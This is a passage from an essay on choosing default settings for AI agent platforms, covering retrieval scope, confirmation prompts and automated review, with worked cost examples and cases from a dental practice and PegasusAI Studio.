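Suppose a narrow scope costs an agent's users $50 a week in missing answers until someone complains and gets it fixed after two weeks, for a total of $100. A scope that is too wide might do only $10 of harm a week to people's privacy but go unnoticed for a year, for a total of $520.

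The result depends on people noticing that the scope is too narrow. The warehouse worker who missed two days of leave had no way to tell. A platform can help by making the agent list where it searched. An employee who reads "Searched: leave policies" may then think to ask about the October email.

Agents can cause harm by doing nothing as well as by acting, and strict settings can lead people to remove every protection at once. If a vendor counted only the harm from agents' actions, the rule would always favour the strictest setting. When the vendor counts both kinds of harm, the rule supports a narrow scope whose limits users can see, and checks before permanent actions but not prompts before every action.

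### Defaults that make someone speak up

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a default can be useful because people don't want to keep it, and they called this a penalty default. Their argument helps explain *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a broken shaft for replacement, but the court didn't make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits. If carriers don't owe such losses by default, a customer with unusually high stakes has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

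A blank retrieval scope could work the same way. If blank meant "search nothing", builders would have to name the folders an agent needs, which would show the administrator and the platform what the agent is for. OpenAI's workspace agents already come close to this, while Microsoft's specification does the opposite for files.

Penalty defaults work less well if people can escape them without revealing anything. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, point out that when a choice takes a lot of effort to understand, people may opt out of a default without informing themselves. Claude Code users did something like this when they stopped the prompts by allowing every Python program. If "always ask" is meant to make builders identify safe actions, the platform should let them exempt one action at a time, such as emails to a particular address, without also offering "allow everything".

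The vendor sometimes knows more than the customer. A large customer could propose a contract that makes the vendor pay for losses from an unchanged default unless the vendor has disclosed how often its automated review misses dangerous actions. A vendor whose review rarely misses them would then have a reason to publish its figures.

### Fitting the default to the task or the person

A vendor can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving different agents different defaults. Carroll and colleagues note that their analysis still applies within each group that shares a default. If a platform can tell calendar agents from refund agents, it can give each group its own default, which can suit nearly everyone in the group because they want similar settings.

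Platforms can also adapt to individuals. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users with 31 different preferences, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Agents that took account of these preferences scored 7.6 per cent higher on user experience, with gains of 3.6 to 11.6 per cent across the four models in the main comparison. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring, though their scores agreed moderately to strongly with people's ratings. The study measured how pleasant the interaction was and whether the agent did the task, but not whether asking for confirmation prevented harm.

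An agent that learned from a user's approvals could mistake fatigue for a preference and stop asking the people who read its requests least. An agent can reasonably adapt its pace and level of detail to the person, but whether it needs approval should depend on what the action could do.

Retrieval scope should also depend on the task, and the builder should confirm it. For instance, after a month a platform could list the three folders that supplied nearly all of an agent's useful answers and offer to limit the search to them with one click. Pension participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points when employers similarly simplified the choice, offering workers an easy way to join with some of the decisions already made.

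### When a vendor gains from people leaving the default

A protective default is of little use if the company that controls the product wants people to leave it. US regulators made "no overdraft fees" the default for certain bank transactions, so banks could charge those fees only to customers who agreed to overdraft coverage. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, describes how banks undermined this default. She concludes that protective defaults won't hold when four conditions are present:

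- A company has a strong reason to oppose the default.
- It has access to the customer.
- The decision is confusing.
- Customers are unsure what they want.

All four can be present on an agent platform, where a vendor that charges for usage also designs the screen for turning the prompts off. If a law or a large customer required "ask first" as the default, the vendor could comply and still show a bright "Don't ask again" button on every prompt.

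Willis also warns that the people who opt out of a protective default may be those who needed it most, because they can be the most profitable customers. On an agent platform, they might be overworked teams whose agents send hundreds of messages a day. A vendor should therefore report who opts out and which screen they used. If most opt out through a button that the vendor added to the prompt, the opt-out rate is weak evidence of what they wanted.

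Companies can also mislead people through defaults. In laboratory experiments by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022), defaults were more informative when the person setting them and the person choosing had similar interests. People were also more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. A vendor that recommends approval in its documentation but leaves it off by default in the product is therefore relying on advice, the weaker of the two, to protect people.

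### People who never see the setting

In the pension models, the worker who chooses the saving rate also bears the consequences. The models don't include anyone like the customer who receives an agent's email or the colleague whose absences are recorded in a file the agent reads.

Suppose the wrong setting now costs a refund builder only $80, because customers bear another $320 of the harm. A calendar builder with the wrong setting also loses $80. Switching still costs $100, so nobody changes either default. The results for all 100 builders are:

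| Default | Builders who change it | Cost to builders | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | $3,200 | $12,800 | $16,000 |
| Ask first | 0 | $4,800 | $0 | $4,800 |

Once customers are considered as well as builders, "ask first" is a much better default than "act at once". A vendor that looked only at its builders would choose "act at once", and a retention rate of 100 per cent would seem to confirm its choice.

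Requiring builders to choose a setting themselves doesn't reliably protect outsiders, because even an informed builder may count only the business's own losses. Vendors therefore need to count harm to outsiders separately. They could put a link for reporting mistakes in every message an agent sends, and ask a sample of employees whether they expected an agent to use their files in a particular way.

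When most of the harm falls on people other than the builder, a default may be too weak, because the builder can change it. A limit that only an administrator can lift may be better. Anthropic built something similar into automated review by designing its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. To send them anyway, the user has to leave automated review or run the command personally.

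### A procedure for vendors

No single rule handles every setting, but a vendor can combine them by starting with what each action could do.

The vendor groups the agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and whether they affect anyone besides the user. It should first try to make permanent actions reversible, for instance by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or holding an email for ten minutes before sending it.

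**Set a default for each group.** The table gives a starting point.

| | Affects only the user | Affects other people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Act at once and keep a log | Automated review, with a way for those affected to object |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Ask the user, showing the full effect | Automated review and a person's approval, which only an administrator can turn off |

A vendor can move an action to a lighter check if its expected harm is too small to justify a prompt. Retrieval scope needs a separate default, because a disclosure can't be undone once someone has read the information. The scope should start empty, and the builder should choose the sources during set-up.

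A vendor can test defaults on real use by giving new deployments one of two defaults at random, then comparing mistakes, time spent and complaints from outsiders. This works for common mistakes. Telling an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent takes about 4,700 actions in each group, and more if actions by the same agent tend to go wrong together. For errors that happen once in 100,000 actions, detecting the same halving would take about 4.7 million actions in each group, so planting harmless test mistakes and checking whether the reviewer stops them is more practical.

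**Vendors should publish their reasons for a default and its retention rate.** A useful notice might state that, after a year, 71 per cent of deployments still had the default, 17 per cent had a looser setting, 4 per cent had a stricter one and 8 per cent had copied theirs from another agent. It should also include the default effect measured in the random test. Vendors needn't worry much that explaining a default will stop it working, because in the studies Lemken reviewed, defaults that people knew about were about as effective as the others.

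**Vendors should give notice when they change a default.** If a vendor loosens a default, existing agents should keep the old value until an administrator accepts the new one. If the vendor tightens a default to stop serious harm, it may need to act immediately, but it should tell customers which agents might stop working.

Anthropic followed much of this procedure when it moved Claude Code to automated review. But it switched people who had never chosen a setting to the new default without waiting for them to accept it, and it hasn't published a retention rate.

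### The procedure applied to a dental practice

A dental practice might build an agent to fill cancelled appointments. The agent searches the waiting list, texts a patient to offer the free slot, updates the calendar, charges patients a fee for missed appointments and removes duplicate patient records.

| Action | What could go wrong | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a free slot | The slot stays empty for an hour | Act at once |
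| Text an offer to a patient | The wrong person learns that someone is a patient | Automated review |
| Charge a missed-appointment fee | A patient pays for a visit that the practice cancelled | A receptionist approves, seeing the fee and the appointment's history |
| Remove a duplicate record | The practice loses a patient's allergy information | Move it to a recycle bin at once, and require approval to empty the bin |

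Automated review is the better default for texts when wrong ones are rare and do little harm. The table in the procedure calls for a person's approval, because a text is hard to undo and affects somebody else. But suppose 0.5 per cent of texts are wrong, each wrong text does $5 of harm on average, and a receptionist would catch half of them. Asking the receptionist to approve each text then prevents 0.005 × 0.5 × $5, or just over one cent of harm, and takes ten cents of the receptionist's time. If the texts named the treatment, a wrong one could do far more harm, so the practice should leave the treatment out.

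Suppose 2 per cent of fees are wrong, each wrong fee does $60 of harm to the patient and the practice together, and the receptionist catches 60 per cent of the errors. Each prompt then prevents 72 cents of harm on average and costs 20 cents, so it is worth having.

During set-up, the platform prompts the practice to select the sources the agent needs. The practice selects the calendar, the waiting list and patients' phone numbers, and leaves out the treatment notes. The agent needs to know how long each appointment takes, but a dentist can record that in the calendar without giving the agent anyone's medical history.

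If receptionists have not refused any of 400 fees after three months, the practice can check whether they are still reading them by adding a few obviously wrong fees that the software will never charge.

### Why PegasusAI Studio still asks

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes PegasusAI Studio, a platform on which scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. The agents have three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. At "approve", the default, it does some things itself and asks before others. At "autopilot", it acts without ever asking.

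Like the procedure above, that default treats actions differently according to what they can affect. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

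The platform uses active choice for privacy. During a guided tour, users choose whether the platform may record their conversations with the agent. No answer is preselected, and the question repeats until they reply. The software treats an unreadable reply as a refusal.

Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any type of action to "autopilot" because, they write, "autonomy must follow evidence." They want to see that agents can do something reliably without human correction before removing the prompt. To collect that evidence, the platform records what happens after a computation fails and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. As of November 2026, they had no such feedback to analyse.

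Those records will show how often the agent's repairs work, but not how often a person stops a bad submission. A high success rate would support removing the prompt, but a low one wouldn't show that the prompt protects anyone. Most users so far have been the platform's developers and collaborators who already know the underlying system, and they may read requests more carefully than later users will.

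Anthropic also relied on evidence but made the opposite decision, because its tests suggested that people rarely stopped dangerous commands. PegasusAI Studio has good reasons to be more cautious, since submissions use computers that other scientists share, and approving one takes little time compared with running it. But its developers could hold the approval prompt to the same standard as the agent by planting a few faulty submissions and counting how many users refuse them.
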